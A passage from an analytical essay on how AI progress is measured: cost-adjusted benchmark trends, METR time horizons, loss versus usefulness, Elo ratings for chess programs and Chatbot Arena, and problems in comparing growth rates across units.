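To find out how much this matters, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark results with the prices that companies charged to run the models between April 2024 and November 2025. Their largest sample, for the GPQA Diamond science questions, had 138 prices for 93 models. They converted each score s to ln(s/(1−s)), so that scores near 100 per cent would not flatten the trend, and estimated how fast the converted scores rose. They then repeated the calculation with the cost of running the benchmark as a second explanatory variable.

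Among models that offered the best GPQA Diamond score for their price, the trend fell from 1.30 to 0.68 a year once cost was held constant. A type of model that scores 50 per cent would reach about 79 per cent a year later at the first rate and about 66 per cent at the second. About half of the measured progress was therefore associated with higher spending on answers.

The effect of holding cost constant depends on the benchmark and the sample. It reduced the trend by about 15 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems and by 19 per cent on a set of software repairs, which had only 13 observations. It made no difference for the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, but the effects of cost and time are hard to separate in so small a sample when each model was more expensive than the last.

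Research also made possible some of the progress that appears to come from higher spending, so spending is not purely a confounder, a variable whose effect is mistaken for that of something else. Spending more on longer outputs from an older model would not have raised its score nearly as much, because developers first had to find out how to train models that reason usefully at length. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the shift to such models was worth as much as ten times more training compute.

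*The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18. It also looks at models that anyone can download and run, where competition leaves little room for profit margins. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributes a gain of about three times a year to better algorithms. This is close to the 2.7 times implied by Ho and colleagues' halving time, although that estimate is for training models rather than running them.

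### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the system works.

METR paid software engineers to attempt a set of tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks in the version it used until mid-2026, it relied on an expert's value instead. It then ran each AI system several times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

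ln(p/(1−p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The 50 per cent horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. If a is 6 and b is 1, the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The same system would succeed on about 29 per cent of two-hour tasks, and its 80 per cent horizon would be about 25 minutes.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, but Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives that figure a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks in the set were long enough to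 test such a model.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026 and uses a much longer set of tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now have a horizon of about one working week, and that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the older rate.

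Errors in the human times affect the horizon far more than its trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. No variation of the analysis, however, changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same. The trend could change if METR assigned stronger engineers to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but this possibility is untested.

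Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but a constant doubling time doesn't prove that ability has improved at a constant pace.

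### Better prediction and useful ability

The main objection to loss as a measure of progress is that people don't use language models to predict newspaper articles. Loss is an average over every word, and most words matter little. Suppose a 1,000-word text contains the answer to a mathematics problem, and a new model raises the probability of that one word from 1 to 90 per cent. The model can now solve the problem, but its average loss on the text falls by only 0.0045 and its perplexity by less than 0.5 per cent. Slightly better prediction of commas could reduce loss by the same amount.

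Models with lower loss have tended to be more capable, at least among models built in the same way. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured time horizons directly for Llama and otherwise inferred them from benchmark scores. The horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute on logarithmic scales, with a similar slope in each case. A single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks.

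The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Meta had trained its Llama models on the same text regardless of their size, so the biggest ones used their training compute inefficiently. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used a scaling law to calculate each model's loss, and replaced its actual training compute with the smallest amount that could have produced that loss. This raised the share of variation explained to 94.9 per cent, which suggests that loss is a better predictor than training compute of how long a task a model can complete. The evidence is limited to 30 data points from two model families, and the losses were calculated rather than measured.

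Loss is less closely linked to usefulness when models are built in different ways. Developers now do much of their work after the initial training on text, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or rewarding it for correct solutions. This work can make a model far more useful without lowering its loss on ordinary text. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out such improvements, so their estimate covers a shrinking part of what developers do. Since 2024, loss has probably understated progress in the abilities people pay for.

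Time horizons come closer to measuring useful work, but METR's main tasks all have answers that a program can check. Developers can use automatic checks to train models, so progress may be fastest on the kind of task that the horizon measures. In its November update, METR tried some tasks that require judgement. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

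Companies' own figures support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with time horizons extrapolated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam did not use METR's measured horizons for these models. Work inside a company is also less clearly specified than a test, and an employee who already knows the project may finish in an hour what would take an outside engineer a day.

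## The case for Elo ratings

Elo ratings require only opponents, so they don't depend on a steady supply of tasks hard enough for the newest models, as benchmarks and time horizons do. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system around 1960 to rank chess players by their results against one another, and it works for any competitors that can win, lose or draw.

### How the formula works

Suppose every player has a strength, π, and that a player's chance of winning equals its share of the two players' combined strength:

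chance that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A player of strength 3 then beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. A rating is the logarithm of strength, stretched by a factor of 400:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(π)

Dividing the top and bottom of the first equation by π_A, and writing Δ for A's rating minus B's, gives the Elo formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, so the expected score is the average number of points per game. The odds in A's favour are 10^(Δ/400). A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, and every 120 points doubles the odds.

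| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 50 | 57% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 120 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

After each game, the classic system moves both ratings by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the multiple is 20, a player with an expected score of 0.76 who loses to someone rated 200 points lower drops 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points, and the winner gains the same number. Other systems calculate all ratings at once by finding the values that best predict all recorded results.

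### Chess ratings as a long record

The Elo formula sets no upper limit on ratings, so a program that wins every game against its old opponents can be rated against stronger ones. The scale is also logarithmic, so a steady gain of 50 points a year multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Researchers don't have to invent a conversion, as they do for perplexity.

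Chess ratings also go back much further than most benchmarks. For their chess series, Douglas and Verstyuk used the top rating at the end of each year from a list by the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which tested programs by playing them against one another on standard computers. The top rating rose by 1,942 points between 1984 and 2020, or about 54 a year.

| Year | Leading program | Hardware | Rating |
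|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 4 MHz processor | 1631 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 36 MHz processor | 2138 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | 450 MHz processor | 2607 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 1.2 GHz processor | 2935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 2.4 GHz, four cores | 3238 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | 2.4 GHz, four cores | 3366 |
| 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | 3.6 GHz, eight cores | 3406 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3.6 GHz, eight cores | 3573 |
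| 2023 | Lc0 0.26.3 | Graphics card | 3586 |

Comparing Elo ratings with papers and patents on a logarithmic scale requires logarithms to the same base. Douglas and Verstyuk divided the ratings by 400, which gives a logarithm to base 10, but they took natural logarithms of papers and patents. To put chess on the same scale, they would also have to multiply by 2.3. The top rating rose by about 44 points a year from 2000 to 2022. With this conversion, the odds double every 2.7 years, which agrees with the 2.5 to 3 years that Douglas and Verstyuk report. Without it, the doubling time would be 6.3 years, and chess would look much closer to the predictions of their production function.

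### Drift, cycles and draws

As with Epoch AI's index, only differences between ratings affect the predictions. The overall level of the ratings depends on who is in the pool and how the organisers calculate the ratings, and either can change. The SSDF tied its scale to human play in 2000 by having people play against the programs, but small shifts continued after that. Deep Rybka 3 led the list with 3238 points in 2008, 3232 in 2009 and 3227 in 2010, although the program had not become weaker and ran on the same type of computer each time.

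Ratings can also shift by larger amounts. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compared several chess lists and found that all the top programs on one of them dropped by around 200 points at the same time in 2012, equivalent to about four years of progress at 50 points a year. The older programs were still available, so the best available play can't have become worse, and Grace suspects that the rating method changed.

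Giving each player a single number also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70 per cent of games. If they all play one another equally often, they get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even contest in every pairing. If the organisers then add several programs that play like B, A's rating rises even though A has not changed.

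Draws create a practical ceiling on chess ratings. A program that wins 10 per cent of its games against a rival and draws the rest has an expected score of 0.55, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 points. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so rating gaps between programs should shrink as they approach it. The SSDF leader gained only 13 points between 2020 and 2023, when the list ended.

### Separating hardware from software

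Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that early chess programs didn't rely on machine learning. Programmers wrote rules for judging a position, and the program applied them as it searched through possible moves. Neural networks reached the top of the Swedish list only with Stockfish 12 in 2020. The record before then mostly measures progress in a different branch of artificial intelligence.

Computers also became much faster over the same period, and a faster computer improves a program's play even if nobody changes the program. Computing power therefore enters the production function twice, as an input to research and through the machines that play the games. To measure what researchers contributed, economists have to subtract the effect of hardware.

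In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who co-designed the chess machine Belle, made versions of it that differed only in how many moves ahead they searched, and had them play each other. As Grace recounts, each extra level of search added about 200 points for ratings between 1400 and 2000, and less above that. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that searching one more level required six times the speed. Together these figures imply that each doubling of speed added about 77 points.

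Levy and Newborn also found that from 1978 to 1989 the best programs gained 200 points for each level that faster hardware added to their search. Grace points out that this would mean better software contributed almost nothing to the gains in those 11 years, which seems implausible.

Comparing programs on equal hardware isolates the effect of software. On another rating list, Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, was rated 2892, and the later Rybka 4.1 was rated 3102 on equivalent machines. Better software therefore added 210 points within one family of programs, though Grace notes that nearly all the progress after 2006 came in a single jump.

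That jump is hard to interpret on the Swedish list, because the SSDF introduced Deep Rybka 3 and new computers at almost the same time in 2008. The new machines had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The top rating rose by 303 points, while the average program gained 120. If the average gain measures the effect of the hardware, about 180 points came from the new program. There was also a large jump on lists that had not changed their hardware.

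Grace concludes that chess programs improved by about 50 points a year over four decades and that hardware may account for roughly half of this, but calls the estimates very noisy. By a rough calculation, software accounts for a somewhat larger share in later years. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by 226 points from 2001 to 2007, 128 from 2008 to 2016 and 172 from 2017 to 2021, with the hardware unchanged within each period. Together these are 526 of the 869 points gained since 2001, or about 60 per cent. The remaining points came in the two years when the SSDF changed computers, and some of those were also due to new programs.

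### The Stockfish estimate

For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues converted ratings into algorithmic efficiency and then estimated how strongly efficiency depends on research effort. They started from figures on how much Stockfish gains when it has more computing power:

efficiency gain = exp(ΔE / 142.987)

ΔE is the rise in the rating. A gain of 99 points is equivalent to doubling the program's speed, and a gain of 400 points to making it about 16 times as fast.

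They had 255 observations of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. To measure effort, they counted the tests completed each day on Fishtest, a platform that distributes trial games for proposed changes across many computers. They fitted a version of the Jones equation that included random variation, with occasional upward jumps.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | Doubling the number of tests raises the growth rate of efficiency by 31% |
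| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | Doubling efficiency lowers its growth rate by 28% if testing stays the same |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 | In the long run, doubling the number of tests multiplies efficiency by 1.77 |

The fitted r of 0.825 is about a third of the 2.4 that comes from dividing the two growth rates. At that value, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent, well below the actual 55 per cent. The fitted equation implies that Stockfish was still making the fast gains of a young project and that its progress would slow unless testing grew faster.

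The data also provide some evidence that effort matters. Erdil and colleagues compared their model with one in which the number of tests has no effect (λ = 0), and rejected the second model at p = 0.004. They then fitted both models to the first 80 per cent of the observations and used them to predict the rest. The model with effort did better by 2.79 nats of log-likelihood, which means the held-out data were about 16 times as probable under that model. Erdil and colleagues consider this only a slight advantage.

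A jump in Stockfish's efficiency in 2020, when it began to evaluate positions with a small neural network, complicates the comparison. Erdil and colleagues deliberately put the jump in the first 80 per cent of the data. Otherwise neither model would have been fitted to data with a large jump, and the test would mainly have favoured whichever model happened to allow for one. Even the fitted model rarely produces a jump as large as the real one.

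The method behind the jump came from computer shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, so measuring effort by tests on Fishtest leaves out the work of inventing it. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could reasonably count either only the people working on leading chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs, and that the choice affects the result.

Another problem is that effort may respond to progress as well as cause it. For example, volunteers may donate more computing time when Stockfish looks promising. Marschak and Andrews described this problem, which economists call endogeneity. The usual remedy is an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing effort. Erdil and colleagues found no suitable instrument and warn that correcting for the problem could overturn their finding that effort matters.

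The estimate of r also depends on how many rating points a doubling of speed is worth. In the Jones equation, r is inversely proportional to that number. It is 0.825 at 99 points, but would be about 1.1 at the 77 points implied by the Belle experiments and about 1.4 at 60 points, a figure Grace found on chess forums. The two lower figures describe older programs, so 99 is probably the better choice for Stockfish. But the standard error of 0.15 doesn't include this uncertainty, and even that error alone doesn't rule out an r slightly above 1.

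### Chatbots rated by their users

Since 2023, Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has applied the same idea to language models. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Users can ask anything and don't need to know the correct answer, so the test covers open-ended requests that most benchmarks leave out. New questions arrive every day, so they are harder to memorise than a fixed set.

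Arena first used Elo's method of updating ratings after each result. It now fits a Bradley-Terry model to all votes together and converts the estimated strengths to a similar scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for this to work: the votes must come from an unbiased sample, strength must be transitive, and chains of common opponents must connect all the models.

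Arena adds terms to the equation to correct for known biases:

ln(odds that A wins) = s_A − s_B + b · x

Here, s is a model's score before conversion to the Elo scale, x marks some feature of the comparison, and b is the estimated effect of that feature. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began in May 2026 to count votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. Users in those chats favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

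### Private testing

Singh and colleagues examined data on two million votes and 243 models. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Their main objection is to private testing, in which Arena let developers test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously and then release the one with the best score. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to its release of the Llama 4 models in April 2025.

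The best of many scores is usually too high, because every score contains some luck. If 27 identical models are scored with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true level. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale with two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

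Arena correctly replied that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than the margin of error, but a developer who picks the highest score benefits from that kind of error. The size of the benefit is unclear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the versions' scores vary. It calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in.

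If a developer tests 27 different versions of a model and releases the one that scores best, new votes will remove the part of its lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from real differences between versions. Arena considers such testing a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. For measuring progress, it is a problem if developers find versions that appeal to voters but are no more capable. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference.

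Willison also criticised Arena's first response to the paper for not addressing the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform in long and consequential tasks.

### Unequal access to data

Developers also learn from the questions that users ask their models on Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8 per cent for open models and put their share at 40.9 per cent. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper's figure of 8.9 per cent covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight models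 brings the total to 38.6 per cent.

Singh and colleagues tested how useful the data are by training three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site, the copy trained without Arena data beat a reference model 23.5 per cent of the time, and the copy trained with 70 per cent Arena data beat it 49.9 per cent of the time. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent, so the gain appears to be specific to Arena's style of question.

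Arena fairly points out that a language model judged the answers in this experiment, so it doesn't show that human voters would have preferred them. However, scores on Arena-Hard have had a 98.6 per cent correlation with the human rankings. Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3 per cent of the site's questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month.

### Comparing models from different years

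The rules of chess have stayed the same for as long as the Swedish list has existed, but the questions on Arena have changed. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9 to 43.5 per cent. A model that writes poor Russian would do worse on the later questions, but if Arena has retired the model, its rating still reflects the earlier questions.

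Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. They simulated the effect of withdrawing a model, using four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90 per cent of the time on the first task but only 20 per cent on the second. When the second task became more common and they withdrew one model halfway through, the final ranking of all four differed from the ranking when all four stayed in.

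This weakness matters more for measuring progress over years than for choosing a model today. Users may never have compared a 2023 model directly with a 2026 model, so the gap between their ratings depends on a chain of comparisons with models in between, made on changing questions. Rerunning old models on current questions would give a more direct comparison, if they are still available.

### Arena in 2026

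Arena has adopted some of the changes its critics asked for. It publishes a list of retired models and marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. It also filters out users with abnormal voting patterns. But Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions of a model and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had called for Arena to publish every score and limit the number of versions.

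The gaps at the top are now small. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, put Claude Fable 5 first in the week to 2 August 2026, with 1509 points and a margin of error of 6 points after 17,799 votes. IT之家 reported that by the week to 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527. If the scale stayed the same, the new leader would win about 52.6 per cent of votes against the old one. The models ranked seventh to tenth were within two points of each other.

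One of those ties suggests that voters may have trouble detecting further progress. Claude Fable 5.2, which entered the ranking that week, had 1503 points, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which joined in February. Fable 5.2 is far ahead of Opus 4.6 in other tests, including long programming tasks. Many people ask a chatbot questions that both models answer well, and their votes then depend mostly on taste. The formula sets no maximum rating, but a model can't extend its lead if users no longer notice that its answers are better.

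In June 2026 Arena launched a separate ranking for longer tasks, which avoids relying on votes alone by using signs such as whether people download the finished files, express disapproval or have to repeat a request. Arena is still changing these measures. In September it redefined its score for following corrections, because the old version gave no credit to models that got things right the first time. In October it redefined a score based on command-line errors, and many models changed position.

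## Whether growth in one measure can be compared with growth in another

Papers, patents, benchmark records and chess ratings all rise over time, and their growth looks similar on a logarithmic scale. Douglas and Verstyuk describe their six measures as generally consistent and treat them as measures of the same output. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also compares growth across units, fitting exponential curves to several AI metrics and comparing their doubling times with Moore's law. It projects that AI will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030, or about 200 times as capable as GPT-5. These figures imply that GPT-5 is about 25 times as capable as GPT-4.

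The opposing view is that a percentage increase means something different in each unit. If a chess program's rating rises by 10 per cent, from 3500 to 3850, it becomes a 7.5 to 1 favourite against its earlier version. That is hardly comparable to a 10 per cent increase in the number of papers published. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this problem measure-dependence. Chess programs have improved linearly in rating points and exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent, and Ord finds it unclear which description is better. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves the same question open for AI in general. If effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) keeps growing exponentially, capabilities may grow linearly, exponentially or anything in between.

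### How the 2025 study converted its six series

Douglas and Verstyuk put all six measures on one logarithmic chart, which required a different conversion for each type of data.

| Series | Conversion | Base of logarithm | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Logarithm of the yearly number | Natural | Flow |
| Patents | Logarithm of the yearly number | Natural | Flow |
| Language modelling | Perplexity converted to a score between 0 and 1, then the logarithm | Natural | Level |
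| Image classification | Top-5 accuracy converted to a score between 0 and 1, then the logarithm | Natural | Level |
| Chess | Elo rating divided by 400 | Not stated; the Elo formula implies 10 | Level |
| ASOTA index | Logarithm of the index, set to 1 in 2009 | Not stated | Level |

The doubling time reported for chess makes sense only if that series was also converted to natural logarithms. For the ASOTA index, the paper doesn't explain how the logarithm was made to equal 1 in 2009. Adding a constant would not change the growth rate, but dividing by the logarithm's 2009 value would. If that value was 0.5, dividing by it would double the growth rate.

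The chart's caption says that all series were "standardized to a common metric", the number of papers published annually. This may mean only that each line was moved up or down to the level of the papers line, which doesn't affect slopes. But standardizing often also means dividing each series by its standard deviation, which gives them all the same spread and makes short series look steeper. The paper doesn't specify which was done. The chess figures favour the first reading, because the rating list gives a doubling time of 2.7 years without any such division. The chart's axis also uses base-10 logarithms, but that rescales every line equally.

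Image-classification accuracy that starts at 72 per cent can never double, yet the paper reports doubling times of around 2.5 to 3 years for machine-learning benchmarks. If those benchmarks include ImageNet, accuracy must have been converted to another scale by a formula the paper doesn't give. Using the error rate instead would show faster progress than the paper reports, since it fell from about 28 per cent in 2010 to 2 per cent in 2017, halving every 1.8 years.

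### From 90 to 99 per cent

Suppose a program's accuracy on a test rises from 90 to 99 per cent in five years.

| Unit | Before | After | Change | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 99% | Up 10% | Doubles in 36 years |
| Odds of a correct answer | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 11 times higher | Doubles in 1.4 years |
| Error rate | 10% | 1% | 10 times lower | Halves in 1.5 years |

The program improved far more slowly than computer chips do under Moore's law when measured by accuracy, but faster when measured by odds or errors. A further rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent would increase accuracy by less than 1 per cent, but would again raise the odds and cut the error rate about tenfold. On a very hard test, going from 1 to 2 per cent doubles both accuracy and the odds, while errors fall by only 1 per cent. Odds therefore behave like accuracy at low scores and like the error rate at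 high ones, which makes them a reasonable compromise for a series that covers both.

The best unit also depends on what people use the program for. If accuracy rises from 90 to 99 per cent, a business that earns money for each correct answer earns 10 per cent more, while one that pays staff to fix mistakes has a tenth as many to fix. For a job with 20 steps that must all be right, the chance of success rises from 12 to 82 per cent.

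Ord notes that as a system approaches perfect reliability, its average time between failures goes to infinity, while its success rate rises only to 100 per cent. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar to the time between failures, so an infinite horizon would mean only that a system never fails at the kinds of task in the test.

If a quantity grows fast enough to reach infinity by a fixed date, its logarithm reaches infinity by the same date. People who prefer different scales can therefore agree on whether growth is of this kind, as long as both measures can rise without limit. They may still disagree on whether growth is exponential, because the logarithm of an exponential series grows linearly.

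### Doublings of different sizes

Growth rates do have the advantage of not depending on the size of the unit. Counting papers in thousands instead of single papers leaves the doubling time unchanged. But growth rates do change when one measure is a power of another. If the side of a square grows by 5 per cent a year, its area grows by about 10 per cent. Griliches's equation for a proxy, without the error term, can allow for this:

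proxy = a × (new knowledge)^p

If a proxy equals a times knowledge raised to the power p, it grows p times as fast as knowledge. When Douglas and Verstyuk fit their production function, they in effect assume that p is 1 for all six measures, because the productivity term A can adjust for a different a but not for a different p. The number of papers doubles every ten years, and chess odds double every 2.7 years. If p were 1 for papers and 3.7 for chess, both would reflect the same growth of knowledge.

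Estimating p separately for each measure would improve the fits but defeat the purpose, because a curve with an adjustable slope could fit the data at almost any value of α. A straight line on a logarithmic scale stays straight whatever p is, so the similar shapes are some evidence of steady growth in each field, but not that the fields progress at the same speed.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 show how large the differences can be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on its original scale, a rise of 66 per cent. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different zero and unit, the scores are 126 and 150, a rise of 19 per cent. Neither percentage means much, because the zero is arbitrary. The paper also fitted a conversion from its capability scores, C, to METR's time horizons:

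time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

By this formula, GPT-5's horizon is about 48 times as long as GPT-4's. The leading models gained about 0.55 capability units a year at a roughly constant rate, which corresponds to horizons growing 7.6-fold a year. The claim that GPT-5 is 25 times more capable than GPT-4 is therefore meaningful only for the metric used to calculate it.

### Yearly flows and accumulated levels

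Even when two series use the same unit, they can grow at different rates because one is a flow and the other a level. Papers and patents are flows because they are counted anew each year, while benchmark records and ratings are levels that include progress from earlier years. Douglas and Verstyuk define output as a flow but use levels for four of their measures.

Under steady exponential growth, this doesn't affect the growth rate. If a flow has always grown at a continuous rate g, everything accumulated so far equals

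total = flow / g

When yearly output has long grown at a constant rate, the cumulative total grows at the same rate. For example, if a field's yearly output has been growing by 10 per cent a year and has now reached 100 units, on top of 1,000 units from earlier years, the total has also grown by 10 per cent. If the growth rate of yearly output changes, the total's growth rate takes time to catch up.

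| Yearly output from now on | Growth of the total in year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing by 10% a year | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Grows by 50% a year | 14% | 23% | 33% |
| Stays at 100 | 9% | 8% | 7% |

A yearly count would show a sudden acceleration in research sooner than a level would. But a level that starts near zero can grow quickly without any acceleration. If a field produces 100 units every year, its total goes from 100 to 200 to 300, so the total grows by 100 per cent and then by 50 per cent. This may have raised the early growth of measures that began recently. Erdil and colleagues note a similar effect with inputs, where a narrow measure of effort in a new field often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base.

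Economists can remove the mismatch by comparing the yearly number of papers with the yearly gain in a benchmark level, but they first have to choose a unit for the gain. The yearly gain of the top chess program hardly grew between 2000 and 2022 when measured in rating points, but when measured in odds, both the gain and the level doubled every 2.7 years.

### A rule for choosing the form

Erdil and colleagues propose a rule for choosing a unit. The Jones equation is appropriate if exponential growth in research effort should eventually lead to exponential growth in the technology, A. Given a series X, researchers can therefore measure A by whichever of X, log X and exp(X) should grow exponentially when effort does.

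Chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, so the rule selects exp(X). Erdil and colleagues used a conversion of this form for Stockfish, with efficiency equal to exp(rating/143). But the rule doesn't determine the divisor 143. The odds of winning, exp(rating/174), also grow exponentially, but more slowly. Using odds instead of efficiency would lower the estimated returns to research from 0.825 to 0.68.

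The rule doesn't work for bounded scores. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so neither accuracy nor its logarithm or exponential can keep growing exponentially. The odds of a correct answer can, but they aren't among the rule's three options.

Economy-wide productivity is a harder test. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity rises by steps that don't get larger as productivity increases, apart from rare shifts around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Critics reply that exponential growth fits the longer record better. If Philippon is right, productivity has risen in a straight line while research effort grew exponentially. Under the rule, economists would then replace productivity with its exponential, but they could just as well conclude that the Jones equation is wrong.

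The rule can therefore be accused of circularity. Researchers who choose a unit because it makes the equation work can't then use exponential growth in that unit as evidence for the equation. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a related objection to Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find. It accepts the finding in the form they chose, but asks why that form should be the benchmark.

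Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for computer chips fell by 6.8 per cent a year, but this result depends on counting ideas as percentage gains in transistor density. Density grew at a steady 35 per cent a year, so the fall in productivity matches the 6.8 per cent yearly growth in research effort. If an idea were instead a fixed number of additional transistors, the number of ideas would have grown by 35 per cent a year and research productivity would have risen by about 28 per cent a year.

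A different measure can also reverse the result. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) tracked patenting by all American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher increased, even though economic growth was relatively flat. They also found that the link between patents and growth was fairly stable, while output unrelated to patents declined.

The charge of circularity is only partly justified. Once researchers have chosen the equation's form, it still predicts what happens when effort speeds up or slows down, and they can test that prediction on data they didn't use to choose the form. The Stockfish data were sufficient for such a test.

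This criticism is stronger when data are scarce. Erdil and colleagues also estimated returns to research for four other areas of software, using a single figure for efficiency growth in each. They chose starting assumptions under which effort and efficiency would typically both grow exponentially. They acknowledge that the details of these assumptions matter a lot, because the method tends to attribute slow progress partly to diminishing returns. For linear programming, a technique for finding the best way to use limited resources, they estimated r at 1.08, with a 90 per cent range of 0.25 to 3.1. Dividing the growth rates gives 1.51.

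### Computing power as a common unit

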